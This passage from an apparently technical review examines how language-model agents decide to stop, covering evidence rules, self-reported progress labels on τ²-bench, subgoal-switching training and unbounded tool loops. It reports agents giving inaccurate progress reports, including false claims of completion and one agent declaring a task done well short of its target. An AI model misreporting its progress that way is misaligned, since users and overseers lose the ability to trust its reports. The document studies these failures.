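However, preventing a premature stop doesn't finish the task. Neither the rule nor the controller continued needlessly from a complete start, which implies that 31 of the 66 incomplete starts led to a supported completion under the rule, and 26 under the controller. This increase was small, with a 95% interval of 0 to 9.1 percentage points for the difference in supported completions. The rule mostly replaced unsupported answers with runs that did not finish within their budget, which is still an improvement if a user would act on a wrong answer.

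With the rule, an average run took 0.90 more decisions, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than with the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. These increases came from extra work on the certificate and the missing evidence, rather than from continuing after the task was complete.

All the tasks were synthetic questions about small databases, for which a complete answer is easy to define. The program can't detect a requirement that the contract's writer forgot, and it relies on the software that records the tool results to be accurate. If a source is wrong, an answer fully supported by that source will also be wrong.

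### Asking an agent how far it has got

Many agent programs use a simpler signal, the model's own report that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether such reports are accurate throughout a task, using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, for example by fixing a phone connection.

The researchers told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or task completed. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation up to that point and inspected the resulting state of the customer's account and phone. They accepted either of the first two labels before the model had acted, because the state was the same in both cases.

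Of the 11 models tested on the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left out the label. The table shows the share of correct labels for four of the other seven. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, this share was calculated ignoring a formatting error that would otherwise have made many of their labels unreadable.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
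| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were nearly always wrong in the middle of a task. Among the five models that did worst there, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. GPT-6 Astra had no trouble in the middle but often reported a completed task as unfinished, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A program that relied on these newer models' reports would more often let a run go on too long than end it too soon.

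A model can fail to report its progress correctly without having misjudged it. Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted tasks in which they could ask for a report at any stage. Six of seven models scored 29 to 89 percentage points higher at the end than earlier. Most of the failures were missing reports, or tool calls made in place of a report. Telling the model the correct stage did not generally close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the main cause in these tasks.

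The progress monitor in the Room-to-Room agents was a separate output that always produced a number, so a report was never missing. Training also corrected the estimate at every step. Language models usually get no such training for their progress labels, and they write them in the same stream of text as everything else, so a label can be left out.

Wang and colleagues scored the agents' reports, whereas the navigation researchers mainly measured whether adding the monitor improved the agent's success. Neither kind of study shows that accurate progress estimates lead agents to stop at the right time. One navigation agent stopped despite a very low estimate, and one GPT-5.5 run completed its task even though both reports it made partway through were wrong.

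Using reports to control the run can do harm. In another experiment with eight models, Wang and colleagues compared a program that read progress markers with one that ended the run when the model made no tool call. The completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with markers. In that version, 22.7% of runs ended because the marker was missing, and 1.6% ended because the model claimed completion too early. The two versions also gave the models different instructions, so the markers may not explain the whole difference.

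### Training agents to end their own subgoals

A language model fits the options framework quite naturally. Klissarov and colleagues describe a prompted model as an option whose goal is in the prompt and that ends when the model outputs its end-of-sequence token. In that design, the model isn't trained when to stop on the agent's task, but two papers from 2026 do include such training.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained agents that write three things in order at every turn: KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal (such as "clean the cup"), and an action. The agent copies its old subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH. Unlike option-critic, which has a fixed number of options, HiPER lets the agent use any subgoal it can put into words.

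The learning signal for the switch is close to the one in option-critic:

A = (q − β) × (V_new − V_old)

Here q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is the probability it gave to switching. V_new is the expected return from choosing a new subgoal, and V_old is the expected return from continuing with the old one. Suppose V_new is 0.7, V_old is 0.5, and β is 0.25. Switching then gets a signal of +0.15 and keeping gets −0.05, so training makes switching more likely in that situation whichever the agent chose.

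Peng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain came from using written subgoals, which raised the earlier method's success rate to 91.1% when added to it.

The agents reportedly switched subgoals often early in training, then settled into keeping each one for several turns. The subgoals did not seem to collapse into single steps.

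In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found otherwise when they trained a smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) by the same method. The agent replaced a subgoal that was only one turn old on 55% of ALFWorld turns and 60% of WebShop turns. Subgoals in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns on average.

Their remedy resembles the deliberation cost, but it also penalizes keeping a subgoal too long. They subtract 0.1 from the learning signal when the agent drops a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has already lasted eight turns or more. The table shows the effect on ALFWorld, averaged over three training runs.

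| Penalties | Success | Turns that replace a one-turn-old subgoal | Average length of a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 55.3% | 1.7 turns |
| For ending early | 89.2% | 8.5% | 4.7 turns |
| For lasting too long | 84.1% | 56.5% | 1.6 turns |
| Both | 91.4% | 7.3% | 4.0 turns |

The penalties clearly changed how long subgoals lasted. Their effect on success is less certain, because with three runs the 95% interval for the gain from using both penalties is 0.2 to 16 percentage points. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty for ending early. The gain was largest on tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where success rose from 23% to 81%, although the runs without penalties varied enormously on those tasks.

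The researchers scale the learning signal to a standard size before they subtract the penalty. This may explain why a penalty of 0.1 also worked on WebShop and with a different model, whereas the deliberation cost depended on the size of each game's rewards. A penalty of 0.4 was too large, and success on ALFWorld fell to 87.5%.

The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they report switching behaviour for different models. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also gained about four points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they don't report how often that agent switched. They turned off the original method's optional penalties on keeping a subgoal, so tuning those might have worked as well.

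In both papers, the agent learns when to replace a subgoal, not whether it has completed one. SWITCH can mean that the cup is clean or that the agent has given up on cleaning it. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe a related system, HIPIF, that comes closer to judging completion. At each step, its model decides whether the current subgoal is complete. If it is, the model summarizes that part of the history and writes the next subgoal.

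### Why conversations and tools change the problem

A navigation benchmark can define arrival as a stop within 3 metres of the goal. Defining when an agent working for a person has finished is often harder. In 20 of the τ²-bench telecom tasks, the agent should hand the customer over to a human colleague, and the benchmark then counts the agent's task as complete. According to Wang and colleagues, the reports on these tasks suggest that some models take "completed" to mean that the customer's problem is solved, which is also a reasonable reading.

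In some scripted tasks, they also removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the whole task was just as unfinished as before. Many of these reports would have been defensible if completion had meant that the agent had nothing left to do. An evidence rule avoids this ambiguity only because someone has already defined completion in the contract.

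A premature stop can also be less final for a language-model agent than for a robot in a benchmark, because a user who sees that the work is unfinished can often ask the agent to go on. In the ordinary version of τ²-bench, the agent's message goes to a customer, who can reply that the phone still isn't working. Another version has no customer to object, and the run ends when the agent calls a "done" function. In one such run, the agent called it when the connection had reached 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200.

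Manzoor and colleagues also allow this kind of correction, since their model can advise a salesperson to end the call instead of ending it automatically. This reduces the harm of stopping too early only if the person notices the mistake, which is harder with a long report or a large program change than with a slow phone.

Continuing too long, however, can do more damage when an agent has tools. A robot that walks past the sink leaves the building as it was, but an agent with tools may write files, update databases or create support tickets, and may do so again in each extra round. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions with no effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

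In one confirmed case, the software called the model again whenever the model's output included a request for another web search. Each round added to the message history, so the calls became more expensive. The code set no limit on the number of calls or the time, so the loop ended only when the output no longer included a search request. Hou and colleagues looked for loops that the code permits, so their count doesn't show how often such loops fail to stop in practice, or how many their program missed.

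The usual training reward does little to discourage extra steps. Peng and colleagues trained their agents on the outcome alone. In their comparison runs, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues added a penalty of 0.1 for badly formatted output but none for taking another turn. Unless later rewards are discounted, an agent that succeeds after 40 turns therefore gets the same reward as one that succeeds after ten.

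Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it has finished, and one more check would reveal any mistake in time to correct it. If a correct result earns a reward of 1 and checking carries no penalty, the check raises the expected reward by 0.05, and checking still helps at any confidence below 100%. If checking carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent should run the check at 95% but stop at 99%.

A discount can penalize waiting. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) uses one to decide how long a model should reason before each action. With a discount of 0.99 per checkpoint, waiting until the next checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing the same action as full reasoning by at least 1% of its current value.
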